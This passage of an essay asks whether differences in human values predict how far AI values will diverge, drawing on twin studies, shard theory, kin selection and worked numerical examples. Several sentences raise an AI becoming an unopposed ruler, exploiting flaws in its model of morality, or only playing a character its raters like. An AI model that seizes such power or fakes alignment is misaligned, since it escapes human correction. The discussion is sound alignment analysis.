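Carlsmith does not endorse the argument. He thinks that a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips, and that each of the argument's assumptions is open to question. But he argues that anyone who accepts those assumptions for AI needs a reason not to apply them to people.

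The economist Robin Hanson had already made a similar challenge in *AI fear is mostly fear of future* (2023), which argues that people's descendants were never going to share their values anyway. Human cultures vary enormously, they have changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy, and Hanson expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold within about a century. Most people who answered Hanson said they worried much more about AI than about future humans, who they presumed would keep more of what they value, but they could say little about why.

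In an exchange with Hanson, retold by Frank Lantz in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the AI researcher Katja Grace suggests that people's instrumental values change a lot, while a core, such as wanting to experience happiness, stays much the same because humans are a particular kind of animal. Hanson answers that people in the ancient world cared little about happiness compared with us.

Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, doubts that the ancient Greeks would be as horrified by modern values as Hanson supposes, if they could think them over. Perhaps Aristotle, who defended slavery, would see that it was wrong. Carlsmith also points out that if Hanson's premise holds, and our descendants would make a world we would find worthless on reflection even without AI, then we have reason to worry about them too, and AI is no safer.

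### Anna divides 100 units

A small example helps to separate what makes differences in values harmful. Anna and Ben (not the parents who wanted the same school place) both care about gardens and music. Anna gives gardens a weight of 0.55 and music 0.45, while Ben gives gardens 0.45 and music 0.55. Anna has 100 units of resources to divide between gardens and music, and she does so without consulting anyone.

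Suppose first that both goods have diminishing returns, so that the value of each grows with the square root of what Anna spends on it. If she spends x on gardens, she wants the largest possible value of

0.55√x + 0.45√(100 − x)

Anna's best split is proportional to the squares of her weights, with 59.9 units for gardens and 40.1 for music. Ben would have chosen the reverse. He values Anna's split at 6.97 and his own at 7.11, so hers gives him 98% of the value of his best possible outcome.

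Now suppose returns are constant, so the hundredth unit is worth as much as the first. Anna gets more value from every unit if she spends it on gardens, so she spends nothing on music. Ben values the result at 45, when he could have had 55.

In the third version, Anna values only gardens, and Ben's value is the amount of gardens multiplied by the amount of music. Ben would do best with 50 of each, which gives him 50 × 50 = 2,500. Anna again spends everything on gardens, so Ben gets 100 × 0 = 0.

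| Version | Anna's split (gardens, music) | Ben's share of his best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Weights differ slightly, diminishing returns | 59.9, 40.1 | 98% |
| Weights differ slightly, constant returns | 100, 0 | 82% |
| Anna does not value music, Ben needs both | 100, 0 | 0% |

The small difference in weights makes the outcome slightly worse for Ben in the first version and moderately worse in the second. Only the missing element ruins the outcome for him, as in Yudkowsky's cases, because gardens don't make up for the lack of music even if he loves them as much as Anna does.

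*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how to make the long-term future go well, generalises the third version. Suppose the value of a future is the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages only 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48. If values work like this, a future can do well in most respects and still lose nearly all its possible value.

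The result depends on the factors often being close to zero. If all five factors were 0.9, their product would be 0.59. Two people who both care about happiness, freedom and diversity, but rank them differently, are much less likely to leave out one of these values than an agent that never held it.

### What power adds

In all three versions, Ben's share would be the same if Anna had 100 billion units to divide. But greater wealth does change which wishes a person spends it on. Suppose someone values comfort at 10√c and a grand project, such as filling galaxies with gardens, at 0.01p, where c and p are the units spent on each. Comfort is the better buy until c reaches 250,000. A person with less than that spends nothing on the project, but a person with a billion units spends 99.975% on it. So two people who both buy only comfort today might have quite different projects.

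*Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) argues more generally that as people become immensely rich, they end up spending most of their resources on the wishes whose returns diminish most slowly. These wishes need not be generous, since someone might want to own more galaxies. On this view, great power moves people from the first version of the example towards the second.

Power also gives an agent new options, which can make the same difference in values matter more. Suppose returns are constant, the world already has plenty of music, and a new machine turns each unit of resources into three units of gardens while destroying 2.4 units of music. By Anna's weights, this is worth 0.55 × 3 − 0.45 × 2.4 = 0.57 per unit of resources. That is slightly more than the 0.55 she gets from ordinary gardening, so she uses the machine. By Ben's weights, the result is worth 0.45 × 3 − 0.55 × 2.4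 = 0.03, about 5% of the 0.55 he would get if the unit were spent on music.

But such a machine might not exist. If new inventions could improve or worsen the two goods in any combination, up to some overall limit, Anna's favourite combination would give Ben 98% of the value of his own favourite, because their weights are so similar. Whether small differences in values become disastrous therefore also depends on which options are available, and nobody knows what options a vastly more capable agent would find.

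### Do small errors generally ruin value?

Grace doubts this in *But exactly how complex and fragile*. She observes that in the standard examples, someone writes down human values by hand and forgets a whole item, such as consciousness, much like describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on many faces also makes errors, but it seldom produces a face without a nose. Grace expects a system that learned what human flourishing looks like from many examples to make similarly mild errors. In terms of Anna and Ben, it would get the weights slightly wrong but leave nothing out.

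A reader replied that an agent that maximises a score would look for flaws in its own model of morality and exploit them. A system that generates faces only has to produce typical ones, while an agent searching for the most face-like object in the universe might find something that its model rated highly but that looked nothing like a face. Grace's comparison therefore works better for systems that imitate good behaviour than for systems that search without limit for the highest score.

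Grace also doubts that one AI will suddenly take over and lock in its values for ever. If AI instead becomes a large part of the economy while people can still alter it, the outcome depends on how fast its errors push the world off course compared with how fast people correct them. The world is already full of agents whose aims don't match broad human values, including corporations, political movements and some strange individuals, and laws and social pressure keep most of them roughly in check. Grace admits that this situation is already fairly alarming, but it isn't obvious to her that a somewhat misaligned AI would be worse.

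### Would people agree if they thought for long enough?

Another way to defend the claim that human differences are small is to predict that they would disappear with reflection. Yudkowsky has written that even psychopaths share a moral frame with other people if, fully informed, they would take a pill that made them care about others. He would apply the claim that two agents have nothing to argue about only to things like paperclip makers. Some readers of Carlsmith's essay think Yudkowsky assumes that nearly all humans would end up with similar values, and one of them thinks he is wrong.

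Carlsmith calls the prediction that people would converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Forethought argues against it on the grounds that much of today's moral agreement concerns things like health and wealth, which help with almost any goal. For example, hedonists, who think only the quality of experience matters, and people who think what matters is getting what one wants both recommend curing malaria. Once a civilisation can cure everything, the two groups have to decide what lives to create, and they may want incompatible ones.

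People also have strong reasons to conform. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People who agree because of such pressure may stop agreeing once it ends.

People have also done very little reflecting so far. Forethought argues that the similarity of their present views is therefore weak evidence about where long reflection would take them, just as two walkers who set off from the same spot in different directions are still close together after 10 metres but not after 100 miles. The comparison assumes that the walkers don't share a destination. If there are moral facts that careful thought tends to find, people's views might converge, though Forethought adds that people who learned the moral truth might not want to act on it.

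Another reply, from a reader of Carlsmith's essay, is that many people want, among other things, for others to get what *they* want. This doesn't require people to want the same things. If Anna cares about Ben's wishes for their own sake, more power lets her serve them better, so both of them do better. This might be the best reason to expect human differences to stay tolerable at the extremes, but it holds only if that concern survives reflection and great power. The results on psychopathy and the dictator games suggest that the concern already varies a good deal between people.

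### Population growth and the balance of power

Another commenter on the essay objected that if adding powerful agents with different values made things worse for us, population growth would too, since every newborn will have their own values and will slightly reduce everyone else's share of power. Yet few people think they would be better off if the world had 800 million inhabitants instead of 8 billion. More people bring more trade and invention. The commenter was also not worried by a world of 80 billion human-level agents, nine-tenths of them AI, provided the AIs were not warlike, were part of our culture and did not band together against humans.

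Another commenter in the same thread replied that people's everyday concerns overlap and that most people care about each other to some extent, but that the growth would be a disaster if the newcomers were all psychopaths. The first commenter thought that self-interest matters more, because even selfish people gain from trade and laws against theft.

Population growth shows how people with different values get along under everyday conditions, when no newcomer can impose their favourite outcome on everyone else. It is good evidence that agents with different values can live together while power is spread out, but not evidence about what would happen if one of them could remake the world.

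Carlsmith similarly concludes that people never had a common utility function, and that they live together partly through shared norms and partly through checks, balances and other limits on what anyone can do. Much of the danger in the extreme case comes from assuming that no one can stop the agent.

The example of Anna and Ben illustrates how much a share of power can matter. In the third version, where Ben got nothing, suppose that he controls 10 of the 100 units and spends them all on music. The product is then 90 × 10 = 900, or 36% of his best possible outcome, while Anna still gets 90% of hers. With half the units, he would get his best possible outcome. Ben does this well because he likes the gardens Anna makes, and someone who hated gardens would do worse. Carlsmith cautions that having many AI systems instead of one doesn't solve the problem by itself. If people hold no power and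 each system wants something worthless to us, the systems may just divide the universe among those things.

### What this means for the analogy

Anyone who uses or rejects the analogy has to apply the same test to people and to AI. It would be unfair to judge people by how they behave as neighbours and AI by what it would do as an unopposed ruler, and then conclude that human values differ from each other much less than AI values will differ from ours.

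There may still be good reason to fear AI more, if an AI is more likely than a person to lack something essential, as Anna lacks any interest in music in the third version. The analogy with people cannot establish how likely that is, because almost all people have some experience of boredom, pleasure and friendship. The example of Carlsmith's friends shows only that people can differ in this way too, at least in what they say they value.

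If human differences in values really are disastrous at the extremes, then an AI that had faithfully learned one decent person's values would still be dangerous as an unopposed ruler, by most other people's standards. That is a more troubling conclusion than people usually draw from the analogy. If these differences aren't disastrous, something limits the damage that small errors in values do, and Carlsmith suggests that working out what it is might help us judge how close an AI's values need to be to ours.

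Direct evidence is scarce because nobody has ever had that kind of power. Surveys, economic games and most tests on AI cover situations close to everyday life, so language models that agree on ordinary dilemmas might still disagree in extreme ones.

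## What genes and upbringing give people, and what AI models have instead

Premise 4 is that AI models resemble people in the respects that matter to the argument. The obvious objection is that people have genes, a body and a childhood, and AI models don't. How serious this objection is depends on how genes and upbringing affect people's values. Two questions about that effect are easy to mix up.

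One question is why people's values are alike, such as why almost everyone cares about their own children and why so many societies rank benevolence above power. Another is why people's values differ, such as why one nine-year-old cares more about winning than a classmate does. The two questions may have different answers. Every child who learns to talk has had someone to talk to. That helps explain what these children have in common, but because it is true of all of them, it can't explain how they differ.

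Most of the research is about differences, because scientists can measure those by comparing people.

### How twin studies work

Identical twins have almost the same DNA, while fraternal twins share, on average, half of the DNA that varies between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home at the same time, so if identical twins have more similar values than fraternal twins, the extra similarity probably comes from their genes.

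The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* sets out the usual calculation, which divides the differences between people into three shares that add up to 1. A is the share that goes with genetic differences, C goes with the home and other surroundings that twins have in common, and E covers everything else. Identical twins have all of A and C in common, while fraternal twins have half of A and all of C, so the correlations between twins should be

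r(identical) = A + C

r(fraternal) = A/2 + C

Suppose researchers ask many pairs of twins how much they value achievement, and find a correlation of 0.40 for identical twins and 0.20 for fraternal twins. Then

A = 2 × (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.40

C = 2 × 0.20 − 0.40 = 0

E = 1 − 0.40 = 0.60

The heritability of 0.40 means that 40% of the variance in how much these people value achievement is associated with their genetic differences. It doesn't mean that genes supply 40% of any one person's ambition. The estimate of zero for the shared home means that growing up together made the twins no more alike than their genes alone would have. If the fraternal correlation had been 0.30, the same formulas would have given 0.20 for genes and 0.20 for the home, so a modest change in one correlation can change the estimates considerably.

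### Twin studies of values

*Beyond culture and the family* (2020), by Twito and Knafo-Noam, reviews all twin studies of human values published by then. In most of them, identical twins had more similar values than fraternal twins. The statistically significant heritabilities ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, and the effects of the shared family environment were generally weaker. This range is probably too high, because it leaves out the estimates that were not significant, and small studies tend to reach significance only when they overestimate heritability.

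*Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations* (Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath, 2016) reports on 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11 and their parents. The children and parents read 30 short descriptions of people, such as someone who finds it very important to help others, and rated from 1 to 6 how much they were like each person. The descriptions covered eight of Schwartz's ten values. On average, the differences between children divided up as follows.

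| Source of the differences | Share | Share after allowing for inconsistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 26% | 37% |
| Parents' influence through upbringing | 1% | 1% |
| Overlap between parents' genes and the upbringing they provide | 1% | 2% |
| Other surroundings that twins share, such as friends | 7% | 10% |
| Everything else | 65% | 50% |

The last column corrects for people answering similar questions inconsistently. This noise made up roughly 29% of the variance in scores, and all of it counts towards "everything else", because one twin's careless answers don't affect the other's. Without it, "everything else" accounts for (0.65 − 0.29) / 0.71, or about half, of the remaining variance.

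Including the parents gave a second check on the genetic share. A parent and child share half their genes, as fraternal twins do, so if genes were the only reason for family resemblance, the two kinds of pair should be about equally alike. Averaged over the eight values, the correlation was about 0.36 for identical twins, 0.17 for fraternal twins and 0.12 for a parent and child. Doubling the parent-child correlation gives a genetic share of about 24%, close to the full model's estimate of 26%. The extra similarity between twins could come from shared friends, or from genes that work only in combination, which siblings are more likely to share than a parent and child are. The genes that affect a person's values at nine may also be partly different from those that affect them at forty.

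The averages combine very different results for individual values. Genes accounted for 47% of the variance in achievement and 40% in benevolence, but 12% in hedonism and none in security.

Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Values in Middle Childhood*, tested even younger children, 174 pairs of seven-year-old Jewish twins in Israel. The children sorted 20 cartoon stickers, each showing a character doing something like helping others, by how important the activity was to them. Genes accounted for 47% of the variance in valuing power and achievement, about 30% for two other groups of values, and 0% for valuing novelty and independence. But there were only 62 identical and 112 fraternal pairs, so heritability estimates from the simple formula have a standard error of about 30 percentage points, and the difference between 0% and 30% could easily be chance.

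Families seem to matter more for religion. Uzefovsky and colleagues cite a longitudinal twin study in which shared surroundings accounted for 44% of the variance in religious values in adolescence and 37% in early adulthood.

The causes of the large remainder are mostly unknown. Steven Byrnes's *Heritability: Five Battles* lists luck, such as a friend who happens to introduce one twin to a future spouse, random variation in how bodies develop, and the about 360 new mutations that separate the average pair of identical twins. Researchers have had little success tracing the remainder to things they can measure, such as differences in how parents or teachers treat two siblings.

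### What the method assumes

Critics of twin studies mostly attack the assumption that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins'. If parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike simply because they are identical, the formula counts the effect of that treatment as genetic.

Byrnes points out that similar treatment isn't always a problem. If a strong-willed temperament is partly genetic and makes parents stricter, then identical twins will get similar treatment because they behave similarly. This is one way genes affect how people turn out, so it belongs in the genetic share. The assumption fails only if people treat the twins alike *because* they know they are identical. Some parents are wrong about which kind of twins they have, and studies of these families generally suggest that the assumption is reasonable.

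The geneticist Sasha Gusev is less reassured. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* describes a 1979 analysis of American IQ scores, in which the standard comparison of twins gave a heritability of 0.56. When the researchers also used adopted children, foster parents and other relatives, the estimate fell to 0.33, and parents' cultural influence accounted for 0.27 of the variation in scores. If children take after each parent culturally about as much as they do genetically, the effects of culture and genes can be separated only in families where somebody else raised the children.

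Newer methods measure DNA directly. A study of the whole genomes of 347,630 people of European descent in Britain estimated the heritability of 34 traits and diseases, including height, cholesterol and heart disease (University of Queensland, 2025). According to Gusev's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, this study and two others that used different methods all put the average heritability at about 30%, counting only genetic effects that add together. The average from twin studies of human traits in general is about 49%. According to Alexander's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing Heritability Debate*, both sides of the dispute over this gap agree that the British study resolved it, but they disagree about how.

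Most of this argument is about traits other than values. It suggests that Kandler's 26–37% could be somewhat too high, but gives little reason to think the true figure is zero.

### What heritability leaves out

Nearly everyone has two legs because human genes build two legs. Most people with fewer than two lost a leg through accident or illness, so genetic differences explain very little of the variation, and the heritability of having two legs is close to zero. *How Heritability Misleads about Race* (Block, 1996) gives the same example with fingers and toes, along with an opposite case. When only women wore earrings, wearing them was highly heritable because a difference in chromosomes predicted who wore them, though no gene codes for wearing earrings. Block adds that the heritability of any trait would be zero among a million clones of one person, since clones don't differ genetically.

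A twin study can't show how much genes contribute to the values that people have in common. If genes gave everybody an equally strong wish for company, any differences in how much people valued company would come from something else, and researchers would report a heritability of zero. Affection for one's children might come largely from genes in the same way. Curry and colleagues found almost universal approval of helping kin, and no heritability figure could confirm or refute a genetic explanation for it.

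The same problem affects estimates of upbringing, because a study of families in one country can't detect the effects of what nearly all of those families do. Block retells an example from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. A farmer plants two handfuls of seed from one bag of genetically varied corn, the first in a good nutrient solution and the second in a poor one, and keeps conditions identical within each group. The differences in height within each group are then entirely genetic, so the heritability of height is 100% in both. But the second group is stunted, entirely because of the poor solution.

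Kandler and colleagues found that parents in German families contribute almost nothing to the differences between children's values. They point out that parents may still teach nearly all children that benevolence matters more than power, which would raise everyone's benevolence score and lower everyone's power score without making any family stand out. Culture can also move whole societies apart. Australians and Pakistanis moved in opposite directions on obedience within a few decades, which is far too fast for genetic change.

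Native language shows how large such an effect can be. Byrnes gives it as an example of a trait with zero heritability across the world, because it depends on where people grow up and not on their genes. But a twin study in a town where everyone grows up speaking German would find no differences in native language, and so no sign that upbringing affects it.

### Values that grow from simple rewards

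Genes may help to make people's values alike, but it isn't obvious how. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that genes cannot directly make a person value anything as abstract as a friend's welfare. They would have to build a circuit that detects when the person is thinking about the friend's welfare and makes the thought feel good. But children learn what a friend is from experience, and their brains probably store the concept in different cells, so genes could not specify in advance which cells the circuit should connect to.

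Turner compares the problem to that of an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. Before training, nobody knows which of the network's numbers will represent a tree, so nobody can write code in advance that reads them. Nerve cells in the eye or the tongue, by contrast, are in predictable places, so genes could connect a simple detector of cute faces to the eye and have it trigger a reward.

In the online posts *Shard Theory* (2022), Pope, Turner and colleagues developed this into an account of where human values come from. Genes provide a brain that learns and some fairly crude reward signals, and values form during a person's life. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), uses the example of a friend's smile. By the time the friend smiles, the person's world model already includes the friend. The smile triggers a reward, and the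 brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit or to tell a joke. After many such occasions, thinking about the friend regularly pushes the person towards certain choices. The theory calls this influence a "shard", which becomes active in the situations that formed it. On this account, someone can end up helping a friend even when no smile will follow.

One critic of Turner's argument about the genes pointed out in a comment on the post that older parts of the brain already control bodily reactions such as fear, and that the newer parts learn partly by predicting these reactions. The concept of a dangerous stranger would therefore be linked to fear from the beginning, and just thinking about a man with a weapon can set off a bodily response. Another critic suggested that genes could carry the equivalent of a few pictures of trees and use them to find whichever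 cells respond most strongly to them. Turner accepts that evolution might have found such a method but gives only about a 3% chance that genes can reach several interesting kinds of thought.

One of Turner's reasons is that people born blind still care about others. Their brains are organised very differently, so a circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it.

### Miller's objection from heritability

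In October 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that shard theory makes the mind too much of a blank slate. If genes supplied only a few crude rewards, much the same in everyone, and experience shaped everything else, genetic differences should have little effect on values. But twin studies find that political, religious and moral attitudes are moderately heritable. Heritability also often rises between childhood and adulthood, most clearly for intelligence, while Miller thinks the theory implies that it should fall as people gain experience.

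Miller also thinks the argument about inaccessible concepts proves too much, because it would imply that genes cannot build spines. Genes build a spine without having to locate a finished one. Genetic variants that produce slightly better spines spread, and Miller sees no reason why variants that produce a fear of death or a liking for one's relatives could not spread in the same way.

The theory's developers replied that their claim was about *how* genes influence values and did not imply any particular heritability. One of them roughly guessed that genes explain about half the variance in a typical trait, including values. The developers also argued that reward signals can themselves differ genetically, and that the domestication of foxes suggests they do, since breeders could not have selected tamer animals if all foxes found the same things equally rewarding. Rewards also continue throughout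 life. An AI agent trained by reward acts at random at first, and its behaviour reflects the reward more and more as training goes on. Heritability that rises with age could have a similar cause.

Turner gave mathematical ability as another example. It is heritable, but evolution had little reason to build it in directly. Genes might instead affect it by changing how well certain parts of the brain learn.

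Steven Byrnes, whose writing on how the brain learns had influenced the theory, described in a comment how genes could shape values through learning. Suppose Alice's inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but she has a sheltered childhood and never hears any, so she doesn't hold such views as a child. By adulthood she has read more and met more people, and has probably come across the ideas that suit her. People with similar inborn rewards will therefore tend to end up with similar values, though it may take years.

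Byrnes also distinguishes what people like from what makes them like it. Someone might like thousands of things, including a brand of chocolate, the river in their city and their neighbour Dani, without having a separate gene for each. Some genes affect taste, others probably affect what people find beautiful, and experiences matter too, such as a first kiss beside the river. Byrnes estimates that describing the inborn rewards would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions.

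Miller is right that values are heritable, but this doesn't refute the idea that people learn them. The two sides still disagree about how detailed the inborn part is, but both accept that people are born with reward signals, which are mostly the same in everyone.

### What AI models have instead

The comparison with AI is clearest for language models. If they have values, those values have to come from the sources in the right-hand column.

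| People | Language models |
|---|---|
| Genes that determine how the brain learns | An architecture and learning settings that developers choose |
| Chance in how the body and brain develop | Random starting weights |
| Inborn rewards, such as the taste of sugar or a friend's smile | Prediction error in pretraining, then ratings and task rewards in post-training |
| Family, friends, school and culture | A very large body of text, much of it the same for different developers |
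| A body that feels hunger and pain | Nothing similar, except descriptions in the text |
| Children, parents and other kin | Nothing similar, though a model may have many copies |

A model's architecture is the nearest thing it has to genes, and it probably varies less between models than genes do between people. Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers. They differ in size and in many details, but their developers read the same research and adopt each other's improvements. Each training run starts from different random weights, but Ramidi and Scharp point out that the relations among a network's representations stay largely the same from run to run.

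Because AI models vary so little in architecture, comparing them with each other reveals little about how architecture affects their values, just as comparing people reveals little about why they have legs. If the transformer architecture gave models a strong tendency to care about certain things, they would all have it. To find such a tendency, researchers would have to compare transformers with people or with AI systems of a different design.

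Developers have more control over rewards than parents do. Parents can praise a child, but the child's reward system came from evolution, and parents can't change it directly or read the child's thoughts. Developers decide which outputs earn a reward and how large it is. They might build in something close to human sympathy, if they knew how to write it down, or give a system rewards unlike any a human has had.

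The text that stands in for upbringing covers far more than one child's life, but a model doesn't live through any of what it describes. A child grows up once, in one or two cultures, whereas a model in pretraining processes accounts of millions of childhoods from all over the world. However, a child who touches a hot stove gets hurt, while a model that processes a story about a hot stove only learns to predict what people write after touching one. Similarly, somebody comes to love Byrnes's river because of what happened to them there, and a model has processed poems about rivers without ever having had such an experience.

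Without a body or kin, a language model also lacks many of the reasons people have for conflict. Ana and Ben compete for the last place at the school because each has a child, but a language model has no child to enrol and doesn't need food or a house. It could still acquire self-referring goals, for example by copying the human characters in its training text, or because developers train it to put its own user's interests first.

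### Learning all values and holding none

The text also contains people's disagreements. A model trained on it has to predict the words of utilitarians, priests, con artists and people who hate con artists. A simple example shows why pretraining pushes the model towards something other than an average of their values or the most common ones.

Suppose a model learns from letters to a local newspaper about the dam. Half the letters come from farmers, 90% of whom want the dam, and half from anglers, 10% of whom do. Each letter shows early on whether a farmer or an angler wrote it, for instance by mentioning wheat or trout. The model then has to predict whether the writer will conclude "build it" or "don't build it". Its penalty is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave the actual conclusion, so the penalty is small when the model was confident and right and large when it was confident and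 wrong.

| How the model predicts | Probability it gives to "build it" | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Like a farmer, whoever is writing | 0.9 for every letter | 1.74 |
| By averaging the two groups | 0.5 for every letter | 1.00 |
| By working out who is writing | 0.9 for farmers, 0.1 for anglers | 0.47 |

The model that always predicts a farmer's opinion does worst, because it gets such a large penalty for its errors on the anglers' letters. Pretraining changes the network's weights to reduce the penalty, so it favours a model that can predict both points of view and tell from the context which one is needed. With enough text, this extends to the opinions of every kind of writer. Such a model knows people's values as part of its world model, as a con artist knows a victim's, and it can get a low penalty without wanting the dam or opposing it.

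A pretrained model may still lean one way when the context gives no clue. If farmers wrote 80% of the letters, 74% of the letters would support the dam (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and the model's anonymous letters would support it about as often. This lean reflects who writes to newspapers. It could matter a great deal in practice, because people who publish on the internet are not a representative sample of humanity. But it disappears as soon as the model is given a letter that mentions trout, so it is unlikely to be a value the model holds for its own sake.

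Children, too, hear conflicting values from parents, priests and classmates. Some writers think that people learn most of their moral ideas through language, in a process similar to text prediction, and that inborn drives anchor those ideas. If so, children differ from AI models mainly in having these drives. A child who hears both that cruelty is wrong and that it is fun usually feels some sympathy for the victim, which may help the child decide between the two claims. In pretraining, a network gets the same penalty for failing to predict a cruel remark as for failing to predict a kind one.

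Post-training can favor some values over others. Developers reward certain answers whoever the user seems to be, so the model no longer gains by taking the side of whoever is writing. A farmers' union could take the model that learned from the letters and train it to recommend dams to everyone, while the anglers' club could train the same starting model to oppose them. Neither would have to teach it much about rivers, and both would probably find the training fairly easy, because pretraining had already taught the model to argue either way. Companies with similar aims might also produce models with similar values.

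Rewarding a model for saying the right things could give it lasting values, or could teach it to play a character its raters like in situations similar to those where they rate it. As with Yudkowsky's hundred rivers, it may be impossible to tell which happened from the ratings alone.

### Which way the differences bend the analogy

Comparing people and AI models on genes and upbringing suggests that human disagreement is too pessimistic a guide to how much the models will agree, at least as they are built now. Genetic differences account for perhaps a quarter to a third of the differences in people's values, and the architectures of current models probably differ less in the ways that matter. Culture separates Australians from Pakistanis on obedience, but models learn from largely the same text and so have no close counterpart to that difference. Most models also have no families to favour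 over other people's.

But the twin studies are also a reason not to expect too much similarity between models. The closest human parallel to two models with the same design and training text is a pair of identical twins who grow up together, and in the German study such twins still differed in about half of what could be measured reliably. Some of that difference comes from separate friends and experiences, which two models trained on one corpus would not have. Some may come from chance in development, and the models' random starting weights might have a similar effect. Post-training is another source of difference, since developers' aims can differ most at that stage. A developer could also give one model rewards that no other model has, and it could then differ from other models more than any two people differ from each other.

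How far AI models will agree with people is harder to judge, because twin studies can't measure the causes that matter. If human beings are alike mainly because they are born with similar rewards and have similar bodies, then AI models lack much of what keeps people's values within a common range. On this point the human analogy is too optimistic, as Byrnes and Stoehler argue. Genes explain only about a quarter of the differences between people, but this isn't reassuring, because the figure doesn't measure how much genes explain of what people share.

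Models have no inborn sympathy, but their training text gives them detailed knowledge of what people value, including values nearly everyone shares, such as helping kin and returning favours. This knowledge makes those values easier for developers to instil. Whether it fully makes up for the missing sympathy depends on how post-training uses it and whether the resulting values hold in situations where developers never rewarded them. A model that learned kindness only from text might be as kind as most people, or it might only imitate how kind people talk.

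An AI model's lack of a body could make agreement with people harder in some ways and easier in others. A model that has never been hungry may not care about food as we do, and in that sense shares fewer of our values, but it also has no reason of its own to take food from anyone.

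## What evolution selected for and what AI training selects for

People with plenty to eat still compete. They put their own children first, want to rank above their neighbours and quarrel over partners. Natural selection explains much of this, and some of the goodwill between strangers too. Training selects AI models in a different way, so premise 4 depends partly on which drives training tends to produce.

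### One rule in every member of the family

Natural selection works by comparison. If a gene has a share p of the gene pool, its share in the next generation is

p′ = p × w / w̄

where w is the average number of surviving offspring among its carriers and w̄ is the average for the whole population. If everyone had twice as many children, w and w̄ would both double and the share would not change. A gene spreads only when its carriers do better than average, so a drive that benefits everybody equally gains nothing from doing so.

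In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when selection favours helping a relative. A gene for helping can spread if

r × B > C

Here C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, B is the number the relative gains, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the relative inherited the same gene. r is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Someone who gives up one child so that a full sister can raise three more meets the condition, because 1/2 × 3 = 1.5. Doing the same for a first cousin gives only 0.375, so selection would not favour it.

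This rule can put family members in conflict. Suppose a boy has some food that would add 1 unit to his expected offspring, or 1.5 to his sister's. Their mother is equally related to both, so she wants him to give it to his sister. The boy counts his sister's gain at half, which makes it 0.75 against his own loss of 1, so he keeps the food. His sister counts her gain in full and his loss at half, so she agrees with their mother. All three follow the same rule and agree about what the food is worth to each child. The biologist Robert Trivers described this conflict between parents and offspring in 1974. As with Ana and Ben, the goals conflict because each person's goal is defined relative to that person.

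People don't do these sums in daily life. Selection works through feelings such as affection and jealousy, which only roughly follow the rule. Many adoptive parents, for example, love their children as much as any other parents do.

Competition for partners and status can continue however rich people get. If a village has ten men and ten women, each woman has one partner and one man has three, then at least two other men have none. High rank is scarce by definition. If rank brought more partners or better-fed children, a drive to outrank others could spread, and wealth could not satisfy that drive in everyone at once. It is hard to say how much of any particular ambition comes from this drive, because cultures also teach people what to compete for.

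Selection can also favour cooperation between strangers. Suppose a person who helps loses 1 unit and the person helped gains 3, and after every meeting there is a probability δ that the two will meet again. If they always help each other, each gains 2 per meeting and expects 2/(1 − δ) in total. Someone who accepts help without returning it gets 3 once, and then nothing if the other person stops helping. Helping therefore brings more when δ is above 1/3. If δ is 1/2, for example, it brings 4 instead of 3.

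Trivers suggested in 1971 that gratitude, guilt and anger at cheats evolved because they keep exchanges of help going. His explanation assumes that a cheat loses something when the other person stops helping. Someone powerful enough to take the help by force would lose nothing, which is one reason not to expect ordinary decency to survive great differences in power.

Sharon Street argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that natural selection has had an enormous influence on people's evaluative attitudes. It made some judgements come easily, such as that a child's need is a reason to help the child, rather than giving people a moral code. Street suggests that if we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that the situation called for killing another man's offspring, and women might not hold it against them.

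Street uses this to attack the view that moral facts exist independently of what anyone values. If selection had nothing to do with those facts, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our attitudes matched them. If selection led us towards them, defenders of the view have to explain why grasping them helped our ancestors have children, and Street thinks a simpler explanation is that the attitudes themselves helped. David Enoch replied in 2010 that the match may not be such a coincidence. If survival really is good, creatures that evolved to value it will be at least partly right. Anyone who says that one of the two utilitarians with the button has missed a moral fact needs an account like this of how people could detect it.

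### Selection inside a single network

AI training also selects by results, but it selects very different things. After pretraining, developers usually use reinforcement learning (training by reward), in which people or automatic checks score the model's answers. In a common form, the model answers the same question many times, and training strengthens what produced the answers that scored above average.

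When training compares a model's answers with each other, one answer can gain only at another's expense, as in natural selection. But all the answers come from one network, and training updates that network. An answer has no offspring, so a tendency to favour itself over other answers cannot build up over generations.

Developers then run as many copies of the finished network as they need. In Hamilton's terms, the copies have a relatedness of 1, so a gene for helping would spread whenever the recipient gained more than the helper lost. Something similar happens in the body, where skin cells work for the whole organism and leave no descendants in the next generation. But AI copies have no evolutionary history to make them loyal in this way. Training does not give them the drive that divides the boy from his sister, or the affection between the siblings.

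Some of the mathematics of evolution does carry over. In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average level of a trait changes under selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to a small simulated model whose possible answers never change, only how often it gives them. In that case the equation reduces to

change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s)

where s is how strongly an answer shows the trait and ω is the factor by which a training step makes the answer more or less common. The covariance is positive if the answers that become more common tend to have the trait.

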